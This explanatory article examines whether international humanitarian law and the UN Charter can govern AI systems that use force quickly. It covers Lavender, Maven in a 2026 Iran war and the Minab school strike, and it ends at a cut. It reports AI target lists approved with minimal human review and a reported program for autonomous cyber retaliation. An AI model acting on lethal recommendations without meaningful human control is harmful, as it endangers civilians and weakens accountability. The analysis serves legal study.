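# Are international humanitarian law and the UN Charter adequate for AI systems that make rapid decisions to use force?

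## What do the laws of war and the UN Charter require?

International humanitarian law (IHL), or *jus in bello*, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may use force. Soldiers and military lawyers often call it the law of armed conflict. A separate body of rules, the law on resort to force or *jus ad bellum*, governs when a state may use force against another state, and its central text is the UN Charter of 1945. Governments wrote the main treaties in both fields between 1945 and 1977, for commanders and cabinets who would have at least some time to think. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find and recommend targets, and some weapons choose and hit targets without anyone approving each shot. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the old rules still work when software decides in seconds.

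### Two separate bodies of law

IHL applies once the facts amount to an armed conflict, whoever started it, and it binds both sides equally. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, wants it kept strictly separate from the Charter's rules on when states may use force. Almost every war between states begins with a breach of the Charter, so if a breach suspended IHL, people would lose its protection just when they needed it. The ICRC adds that the people caught up in a war are not to blame for their government's decision to start it. The ICRC's *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello* also argues that if the rules depended on who was the aggressor, each side would claim to be the victim and the dispute would stop the rules from being applied.

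Suppose state A, without provocation, bombs a remote military airfield in state B and kills only soldiers. The strike can comply fully with IHL and still violate the Charter. B now has a right to defend itself, and it bombs a civilian export terminal whose revenue pays for A's bombers. Roscini (2026) argues in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that the law of self-defence may permit a strike on such an economic target if it is essential to stopping the attack. IHL still forbids the strike, because its ban on attacking civilian objects has no exception for a just cause. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, said in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that proportionate force in self-defence must also comply with IHL.

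### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter allows two exceptions. Under Article 42, the Security Council may take military action if it considers that sanctions and other peaceful measures are inadequate. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". That right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately. A Council decision requires a vote of its fifteen members, so a government that uses force on a few seconds' notice will nearly always rely on Article 51.

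The Charter does not define an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that the term covers only uses of force that are serious in scale and effects. On that view, a state can suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States rejects this distinction and treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack that can justify responding with force.

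Whether a state may use force also depends on timing. Nobody disputes that it may do so to halt an attack that is under way. Once an attack has ended and no more are expected, responding with force is an unlawful reprisal. Before an attack has begun, the mere possibility of one gives no right to use force. Several scholars accept a right to forestall an imminent attack, under a standard that goes back to American diplomatic letters about the sinking of the steamboat *Caroline*, while others find no such right in the Charter. Roscini thinks that, if the right exists, it applies only when the attack is unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

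A state that suffers an armed attack may use force in self-defence only if its response is necessary and proportionate. These conditions are not in Article 51 but come from customary law, the practice that states follow because they accept it as legally binding. Force is necessary only if the victim has no reasonable alternative, such as negotiation, sanctions, police action or purely technical defences against a cyberattack. The victim need not try these first if it can reasonably expect them to fail.

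Proportionality in self-defence means that the response as a whole must not exceed what is needed to halt and repel the armed attack. The ICJ has sometimes seemed to compare the scale of the response with the scale of the attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, it found an American operation disproportionate. The operation had destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft after a mine of unproven origin damaged one American warship and killed nobody. Most scholars instead measure the response against its defensive purpose, and treat its scale as evidence of whether it went further than that purpose required. Roscini prefers this reading, since a strict requirement to match the scale of the attack could deny a state its only effective defence.

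Whether a response is necessary and proportionate also depends on how far it reaches and how long it lasts. In 2005 the ICJ found that Uganda had responded excessively to a series of cross-border raids when it took airports and towns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo many hundreds of kilometres from its border. Both requirements apply throughout the fighting. A response that was proportionate in the first week can become excessive in the fourth, so somebody has to keep assessing it.

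### How force may be used

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 mainly protect people who are not fighting or have stopped, including wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Every state has joined them. The United Nations' *Additional Protocols to Geneva Conventions Protecting Civilians in Armed Conflict Still Relevant* summarises a debate in which Switzerland's representative said this was true of few treaties.

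The detailed rules on attacks are in a later treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers international armed conflicts. It had 174 parties in June 2024, according to a United Nations report. The United States, Israel, India, Iran and Pakistan were not among them. The United States and Israel had joined only Protocol III, which created an extra protective emblem. Several of the states most likely to use fast AI systems in war, or to face them, are therefore not parties to the treaty that regulates targeting in the most detail.

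Customary law fills much of that gap. The ICRC undertook a large study of customary IHL partly to establish which rules apply to a state that has not joined the relevant treaty. In the study's chapter *Proportionality in Attack*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) concluded that the ban on excessive civilian harm binds states in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The humanitarian organisation Diakonia cites the study's Rule 15 for the duty to take precautions.

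The Pentagon's Law of War Manual accepts much of this, though the details of customary law can be unsettled. An earlier version of the manual denied that customary law contains any presumption that a person is a civilian. Lawfare, a website on national security law, explained that an update reversed that position, and American commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reported that the same update added a section on feasible steps to verify targets.

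Three duties matter most for AI:

- Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality in attack is the ban on an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.
- Precautions in attack are the duties to verify targets, minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

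If a rocket launcher is parked beside a block of flats, the principle of distinction allows an attack on the launcher but forbids one on the flats. Proportionality requires the commander to estimate how many residents the strike would probably kill, and to hold fire if that would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the launcher. Precautions may mean checking again that the target is a launcher, using a smaller bomb, or calling off the strike if a school bus pulls up.

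The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in ...", so a state fighting off an invasion has the same duties as the invader. The complaint that these rules are too demanding for a defender under pressure is older than military AI. When states negotiated the Protocol, France voted against the article that contains the proportionality rule because, according to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, it thought the rule's complexity would seriously hamper defence against an invader. France entered no reservation to that provision when it later joined the Protocol.

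The two kinds of proportionality are easy to confuse. Proportionality in attack, a rule of IHL, weighs the civilians killed or injured in a single strike against the military gain. In self-defence, proportionality weighs the whole response against the aim of stopping the armed attack. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count in the IHL assessment, but it can help show that a defensive campaign is excessive.

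### Three uses of AI

Most military AI today supports decisions but leaves people to make them. Some of these decision-support systems only organise data, for instance by sorting drone footage. Others forecast what an enemy will do, and the most ambitious recommend a course of action, such as a list of targets to strike.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This is close to the Pentagon's definition, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means. Some weapons that fit the definition contain no AI. Others use a limited amount. Roscini's example is Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, which uses AI to analyse threats and help decide what to intercept.

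Whether a program is decision support or part of an autonomous weapon can depend on how a military force sets it up. A program that proposes targets is decision support if an officer must approve each one. If the force connects the same program to a launcher and removes the approval step, the combination is an autonomous weapon.

AI can also play a part in the decision to begin hostilities. A system might warn a government of incoming missiles, estimate whether an attack is imminent, recommend a response or, at the extreme, launch one. Legal scholars have paid much less attention to these uses than to targeting, as Roscini notes, though the stakes are higher.

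Target recommendations and autonomous weapons mainly raise questions under IHL, because armed forces mostly use them in wars that have already begun. Decisions to start fighting fall under the Charter. A single machine can raise both sets of questions. For example, an air-defence battery that fires on a foreign aircraft in peacetime selects a target and may also start a war.

### Three tests of adequacy

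People who argue about whether the law is "adequate" are often arguing about different things. In November 2026, at the Geneva conference where states declined to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, Russia contended that existing IHL already governs the technology. Most governments, Jurist reported, maintained that nobody had designed the laws of war for automated targeting decisions. Both statements can be true. Each rule in this field therefore has to face three separate questions:

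1. Does the law apply?
2. Can armed forces follow it at machine speed?
3. Can anyone establish a breach, and does someone answer for it?

In general, IHL and the UN Charter apply to AI systems that use force. The ICJ said in its nuclear weapons opinion that the Charter's provisions cover any use of force, whatever the weapon. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. Neither document is binding, but Russia, in its argument in Geneva, also assumes that the law applies, at least in the case of IHL. It is less clear how the law applies to particular events, such as whether a strike that no human intended counts as a use of force under Article 2(4).

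Following the law at machine speed is harder. The Protocol addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which presupposes people who have information and a chance to act on it. Roscini argues that necessity and proportionality in self-defence depend so heavily on context that programmers would struggle to turn them into code. A defender of the existing law can fairly reply that it already forbids any use of a system that would break its rules. But this only helps if a force can identify those uses beforehand and is willing to give up the speed that made the system attractive.

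Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and that breaches one of its international obligations. Whoever accuses the state has to establish both. When an AI system decides to use force, an investigator may quickly learn whose missile it was but never learn what anyone expected it to hit or how many civilians anyone expected it to kill. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on those expectations.

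## How fast do armed forces now use AI to apply force?

Some armed forces have for more than forty years used weapons that can fire without a human order for each shot. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that went to sea around 1980, defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. When the crew switches it to automatic mode, its radar detects fast objects coming towards the ship, a computer works out from their speed and course whether they are a threat, and the gun fires without any further order. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last two kilometres in under seven seconds. Nobody can study a radar track and approve a shot in that time, so the crew must decide beforehand whether to use automatic mode, and after that can only stop the gun.

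Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, works under similar time pressure. People in Sderot, a town next to Gaza, have about 15 seconds between the siren and the impact. The radar tracks the rocket, software predicts where it will land, and the battery fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens people or something else worth protecting. Soldiers supervise the system, but public accounts differ on whether they have to approve each launch.

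These systems mostly shoot at missiles and rockets, which have no one on board, but they can mistake an aircraft for one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had very little time to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. People make the same kind of mistake with less automation. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

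Cyber defence is faster still. Security software can block hostile traffic, or cut an infected computer off from its network, in a fraction of a second, and people review what it did afterwards. Blocking traffic on one's own network is not force against anyone, but hitting back might be. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told the journalist James Bamford in *The Most Wanted Man in the World* (2014) that the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind, which could retaliate with no human involved. He worried that it could hit uninvolved countries, because attackers often route their traffic through computers there. The agency did not confirm the program, so the claim rests on Snowden's word alone.

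### Drones that lose their link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot, who steers by radio using the drone's camera feed. Jamming often cuts the link shortly before impact, so engineers on both sides have added software that can finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself. At 100 kilometres an hour, 500 metres takes 18 seconds. The pilot can watch the target while the link holds, but once it fails, the pilot cannot call the drone off, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

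Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. This gain explains why the technology spread, and the drone does not need to choose anything to achieve it.

Drones that find their own targets would be autonomous weapon systems in the full sense. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian developer who said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

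### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's best-known AI systems in Gaza support decisions and do not fire weapons. One of them, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites to bomb. The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged the system and says an analyst separately identifies each target. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, said an AI system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year there.

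Lavender, which recommends people as targets, is much more contested. Almost everything known about how officers used it comes from Yuval Abraham's article *'Lavender'* (2024) in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, which draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender gave nearly every resident of Gaza a score for how likely they were to be a militant, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. An officer then had to approve each strike. One of the six reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours.

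The officers also said that the military had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 10% were wrong. It then authorised wide use of the list. If the sample was representative, the system had wrongly identified about 3,700 of the 37,000 people as militants. According to Abraham, a separate program alerted officers when a man on the list came home, and the military often bombed him there along with his family.

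The Israeli military disputes most of this. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides agree that software helped analysts and that a human approved the strikes, but they disagree about how much the human did. Nobody outside the military has been able to check.

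### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Harding (2026) reported in *AI at war in Iran* that the count had reached 5,500 after 11 days, and the White House put it at more than 13,000 after 38 days.

Much of the planning ran through the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the system, drawing largely on a public talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by importance, and propose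 a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack for each. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

The officer's part is to pick a target and a plan, which the software lets them do by clicking on a screen. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when. No published evidence contradicts this official position.

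It is harder to say how long a human has to review each target. The figure of 86 seconds measures how often targets were hit, and a review could take longer because many officers can work at once. Much of the reviewing was also done before the war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials describe a list of fixed targets that the US military had built up over decades and military lawyers had examined. Reviewers would check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Nobody has published a review time for targets that appeared after the fighting started. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the window is "exceedingly small".

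The error rate in Iran is unknown too. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures predate the war by at least two years and may not describe the system that American forces used. The White House maintained that all 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones, but Klare notes that the *New York Times* and others reported the destruction of civilian sites.

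### The Minab school

The deadliest reported strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on the war's first morning. The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The building had once belonged to the base but was fenced off and converted more than ten years earlier, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). When staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents to fetch their children, but many children were still waiting when the first missile hit at about 11.20. Airwars (2026), a group in London that investigates civilian deaths, cites a Red Crescent doctor who said that a second missile struck the prayer room, where staff had taken pupils for shelter.

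Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths by the next day and 168 soon afterwards. In April the local prosecutor revised the toll to 156, including 120 pupils. At least 95 people were injured.

The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. It has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard base. In June President Trump said "I don't think it was us", and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report. Anonymous officials have said otherwise since March, when The Washington Post (2026) and the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to American forces.

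What is known of the causes also comes mainly from unnamed people:

- An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years earlier. The people who prepared targets never learned of it. According to The Decoder, the analyst's note was in a tool that had no link to the target database.
- Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software carried repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, and that people ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relates.
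- Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that excessive reliance on AI was one of a series of preventable failures. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, adds that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

Wes Bryant, who used to assess civilian harm at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that the military's list of protected sites was known to be out of date. He said work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

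The role of AI is the most disputed part. Albergotti's sources, also mostly unnamed, blame the people who compiled the target list. They say that analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school, and that AI might well have caught the mistake. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. But Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Only the Pentagon's records could settle who or what put the building on the list.

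Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as reported in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By November the company's sales pitch emphasised civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

On the present evidence, the original mistake was probably human and made before the war. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with earlier American errors, including strikes on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified civilians in 2021. But *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that even if AI did not create the bad intelligence, it made that intelligence more dangerous by turning it into strikes faster and leaving fewer chances to check it. The CNN account fits this argument best because,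 if it is right, the software raised an alarm and people in a hurry overrode it.

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Minab school strike. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth promised to release them "when the appropriate time is right". In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to hold them back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor found that the report was still unreleased. After the 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

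### Imposed speed and chosen speed

In some of these cases the enemy's weapon determines how fast a force must act, and in others the attacker chooses how fast to act. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the people in charge took another ten minutes to decide.

| Use of AI | Ten more minutes would mean | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ship guns, Iron Dome | The missile or rocket lands | Imposed |
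| Blocking a cyberattack | The intruder may spread through the network | Imposed |
| Retaliating for a cyberattack | Usually little, if blocking has worked | Mostly chosen |
| Drone that has lost its link | This drone misses, and another can try | Mixed |
| Lavender | The suspect may move, or may still be at home | Mostly chosen |
| Maven, fixed targets | The building is still there | Chosen |
| Maven, mobile launchers | The launcher may fire or drive away | Often imposed |

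The drone is a mixed case because jamming cuts the pilot out of the attack, but the force that built the drone chose to have it carry on rather than break off. Maven appears twice because it handles different kinds of target. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an American air force officer, also describes a purely protective use of AI in the war that hardly anyone would want slowed down. It cut the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

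American commanders would object to the word "chosen". They say that rapid strikes kept Iran from recovering and let American forces act before Iran could react. This is a good argument for hitting missile launchers quickly, because any left intact could fire the next day, but a much weaker one for hitting a compound that had been on a target list for years. By July, according to the news site Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. American forces could have spent longer on at least some of the early targets.

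The two kinds of speed also reinforce each other. A country that expects a thousand strikes on the first day of a war has good reason to automate its defences, and perhaps its retaliation, to keep up with the attacker.

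## Can the rules on targeting be followed when a weapon chooses its own targets?

Additional Protocol I sets no minimum time for deciding on an attack, and no article expressly reserves the decision for a human. The states that negotiated it in the 1970s had little reason to add either rule, because they were writing for people who could look at a target, think about it and stop. Some of their wording fits poorly when a weapon selects its target hours after anyone last looked.

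### What the wording assumes

Article 57(2)(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are military objectives. The same people must also minimise civilian harm and refrain from disproportionate attacks. During the negotiations, Switzerland complained that the phrase "plan or decide" might burden junior officers with their superiors' responsibility. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, notes similar statements by Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden. Most delegations still wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make grave decisions about civilians. The negotiators therefore considered hurried decisions, but they expected a person on the spot to make them.

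"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. An officer under fire can check less than one planning next week's raid, so the law requires less. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that a force cannot lighten its duties by choosing a weapon too fast for anyone to check. If another weapon would let a person watch the area and call off the strike, the attacker may have to use that one. On this reading, the law still makes allowance for speed that the force did not choose, such as that of an incoming missile.

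Article 57(2)(b) says that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the clause before it, this one does not say who must act. Lawyers usually take it to bind whoever can still stop the attack, such as a pilot or a gun crew. Once an autonomous weapon is out of contact, there may be nobody who can stop it, and the relevant facts may never become apparent to anyone. Jensen answers that the weapon itself must be able to cancel the attack, using what its sensors detect or information someone sends it. He also cites Horowitz and Scharre, two American defence analysts, who point out that since at least the catapult, soldiers have used weapons they could not call back. But a catapult stone lands within seconds, while the Israeli Harpy NG, a drone that hunts enemy radars, can stay in the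 air for up to nine hours.

Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for places such as homes and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* treats the matter as an assessment of the whole situation, which no single threshold can capture. An engineer, however, has to give the weapon some rule for when to fire, such as a minimum confidence score. In *AI Warfare and the Law*, Bill Boothby (2025), a retired legal officer of Britain's Royal Air Force, asks whether an AI system will recognise doubt and whether it will apply the rule about doubt. Even a system programmed to apply the rule can fail to recognise doubt, because image-recognition software sometimes gives a high confidence score to an object unlike anything in its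 training data.

Article 41 protects enemy fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. It covers people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. An attacker must not attack anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as *hors de combat*. The treaty does not specify who should recognise this.

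Tsvetelina van Benthem, in an article on battlefield uncertainty for International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), finds that the law handles uncertainty in two ways. It requires attackers to reduce their uncertainty, for example through the duty to verify targets, and it sometimes requires them to hold fire, for example through the presumption of civilian status. A person can switch between the two by looking again, asking a colleague or waiting, but an autonomous weapon can do so only as far as its designers provided for. Van Benthem adds that AI can create new uncertainties. An officer may be unsure both what is on the road and how the software will classify it.

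### Judging the attack at activation

The main reply to these difficulties is that the commander makes the legal judgement when activating the weapon, and the machine only carries it out. Although the ICRC is a leading critic of autonomous weapons, it agrees about the timing. In its view, each time the weapon selects and strikes something counts as an attack, and that attack begins at activation. IHL requires humans to assess attacks, and activation is the last moment when a human can be sure of doing so. The ICRC finds support in the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply when soldiers lay the mine, not when somebody steps on it. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins and whether several strikes by one weapon count as one attack.

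This solution is difficult for the commander, who at activation does not know what the weapon will hit, or exactly where or when. According to the ICRC, the commander must therefore judge every possible strike, taking into account anything that might trigger the weapon, anywhere in its area, while it is active, and any changes a reasonable person would foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon's targets, area and operating time.

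The same difficulty affects proportionality. Commanders often say they should weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for a group of strikes with a common, limited purpose, such as sending several drones after the radars of one air-defence network. Without such a purpose, the commander must weigh each strike's advantage separately. Otherwise a commander could excuse a strike that killed a family for little gain by pointing to unrelated strikes that went well.

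Charles Trumbull, a former lawyer at the US State Department, accepts that these duties fall on people, who cannot delegate them to a machine. But in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), he argues that the law has never required certainty, only a reasonable assessment in good faith, based on what the commander knew or should have known. Circumstances can also change after a crew fires an ordinary long-range missile. Still, one of Trumbull's examples shows how great the uncertainty can be. A weapon searches for tanks over 100 square miles for 24 hours. Civilians are unlikely to be near a tank in an open field where there is fighting, but an attack on a tank in a city street may kill many of them, and an operator who is not watching may not know they are there.

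### How long a commander's check lasts

Suppose a commander wants to destroy armoured vehicles on a stretch of road. At six in the morning, a surveillance drone shows that no civilians are there. The commander activates a weapon that will circle above the road and strike any armoured vehicle it finds. Civilians drive into the area at random, at an average rate of 0.5 arrivals per hour. These numbers are hypothetical. If the arrivals are independent and the rate stays the same, the chance that nobody has arrived after *t* hours is exp(−0.5*t*). The chance that at least one civilian has arrived is therefore:

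P(*t*) = 1 − exp(−0.5*t*)

This gives a 22% chance of an arrival after half an hour and a 95% chance after six hours. The commander's check is still fairly good evidence at half past six but almost useless by noon. To keep the chance below 5%, the commander would have to switch the weapon off after about six minutes.

Limiting the area also helps. If the weapon covers only a quarter of the road, and arrivals fall in proportion, the rate drops to 0.125 per hour. The type of target matters too, because a civilian can be hurt by being near a real target or by being in a vehicle that the weapon mistakes for one. If the weapon mistakes one in ten civilian vehicles for an armoured one, such errors threaten civilians at a rate of 0.05 per hour.

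| Time since the check | A civilian has arrived | A civilian has arrived, with a quarter of the area | The weapon has taken an arriving civilian vehicle for a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 6% | 2.5% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 53% | 26% |
| 24 hours | Over 99.99% | 95% | 70% |

At the same rate of arrivals, there is a 0.25% chance that a civilian turns up while a drone in Ukraine flies its last 18 seconds without a radio link. The ICRC would not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon if all it does on its own is stay locked on to a vehicle that a pilot has already chosen.

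An arrival may not lead to a death, since the civilian may drive on or the weapon may find no target. The law also permits some expected harm to civilians if it is not excessive. The calculation matters because the proportionality rule depends on what the attacker could expect. A commander who leaves the weapon active for six hours should expect three arrivals on average, and must take them into account at six in the morning even if the road is empty then.

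Real traffic is less random than this. Families flee in convoys, and a road that is empty at dawn may fill up when a market opens. Assuming a constant rate can therefore understate the danger, but a commander who knows the local pattern can use it to protect people. Trumbull shows how in a hypothetical case about a drone that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for one. If ten school buses passed beneath it and the errors were independent, it would have about a 65% chance of mistaking at least one. Trumbull would use the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are probably parked. In a town he would also fit a smaller warhead.

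These precautions are sensible and show that a commander can exercise real judgement before launch. But the 500-foot rule works only if the commander knows where the schools are, and the people who prepared the targets in Minab reportedly did not know.

A weapon could instead check for civilians itself just before it strikes. If this worked perfectly, it would be as good as a fresh check by the commander. If the sensor missed one civilian arrival in ten, the chance that an undetected civilian had entered the area would match the last column of the table, reaching 26% after six hours. The ICRC thinks that such a technical feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. The feature can still affect which weapon a commander should choose.

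### Does a human have to make the judgement?

Jensen, an American law professor, thinks the argument about human control misses the point. He reads Article 57 as requiring that someone or something complete an analysis before an attack, and a machine may one day do this as well as a person or better. He would ask for the "best application possible" of the law, even if no human could achieve it. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, took a similar position in 2019, saying that the treaties aim to protect civilians through distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that human control is useful only as a means of protecting them.

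The strongest support for Jensen comes from how armies already fight. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target in bad weather. The pilot cannot see the target and has to trust the aircraft's computer, the bomb's guidance system and the team, including a lawyer, that approved the target beforehand. The pilot never carries out a legal analysis. If this attack is lawful, Jensen argues, the law cannot require the person who delivers the weapon to judge the target personally. But the example supports Jensen only in part, because the team had examined the particular target. When a commander sends an autonomous weapon to search for tanks, nobody has examined the particular tank or the street around it.

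Article 57 regulates what attackers do before an attack, so Jensen's argument does not mean that only the result has to be lawful. A soldier who fires at a shape in the dark without making a feasible check breaks the rule even if the shape turns out to be a tank, while one who checks carefully and kills civilians through an honest mistake may not have broken it. Accuracy is therefore important evidence about an autonomous weapon, but a commander also needs good reason to expect that accuracy in the place and conditions of the attack.

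The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that a person must decide whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's part in it is good enough. It reasons that states and armed groups can act only through people, who remain accountable. It cites a 2019 report by the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The group called human judgement "essential" for ensuring that these weapons comply with the law. Jensen replies that states have never agreed that the law requires a human to be involved in selecting and engaging each target. Both can be right, because the group did not specify in that sentence when the human must exercise judgement. Greece and Germany said in 2019 that they wanted a degree of human control over target selection. Britain said that year that it preferred to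 spread safeguards across the weapon's whole life, and that direct human involvement in every action might be neither practical nor desirable.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, challenges the claim that a machine can never comply with IHL because it lacks human understanding and compassion. His objection has merit, because the Protocol does not mention compassion, and people who have it still commit war crimes. But the ICRC's legal case depends mainly on what the commander can know when activating the weapon, and the limits on that knowledge would remain even if the machine were very good at its task.

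Boothby takes a more practical approach and breaks each rule of targeting law into the abilities an AI system would need to comply with it. For military objectives, he asks whether the system can assess the setting of the operation or predict how the enemy will use a building. He suggests that a human briefing before the mission might help with the setting. In the review *‘AI Warfare and the Law’ by Bill Boothby*, van Coller (2025) reports that Boothby supports neither a complete ban nor unrestricted development, and thinks new law is unlikely soon. The resulting list of abilities is demanding, but a system that lacks one may still be lawful if a human supplies the missing ability. For example, a drone that cannot tell a school bus from a tank could still be used in a desert where the commander knows there are no buses.

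The ICRC also worries about software that nobody can adequately understand or predict. If the user cannot anticipate what a weapon will hit, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate and compares using it to firing blind. It has particular doubts about systems that go on learning after activation, and about large swarms whose joint behaviour engineers can predict only as probabilities. The doubt about swarms seems too broad, because artillery crews also know only the probability that a shell will land within a certain distance of the target, and the law lets them fire if the likely spread is acceptable. It would be better to ask whether the probabilities are reliable in the conditions of the attack, which is largely a matter for testing.

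Designers also face a trade-off between predictability and the ability to interpret context. A simple weapon that reacts to a radar signal is easy to predict but can detect very little of its surroundings. Today's AI models can describe a complicated scene, including people's gestures and what they are carrying. This weakens the ICRC's argument that autonomous weapons cannot interpret context because they work from generalised target profiles. But the more freely a model interprets a scene, the harder it is for a commander to foresee every strike it might make.

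### Missile defence at sea

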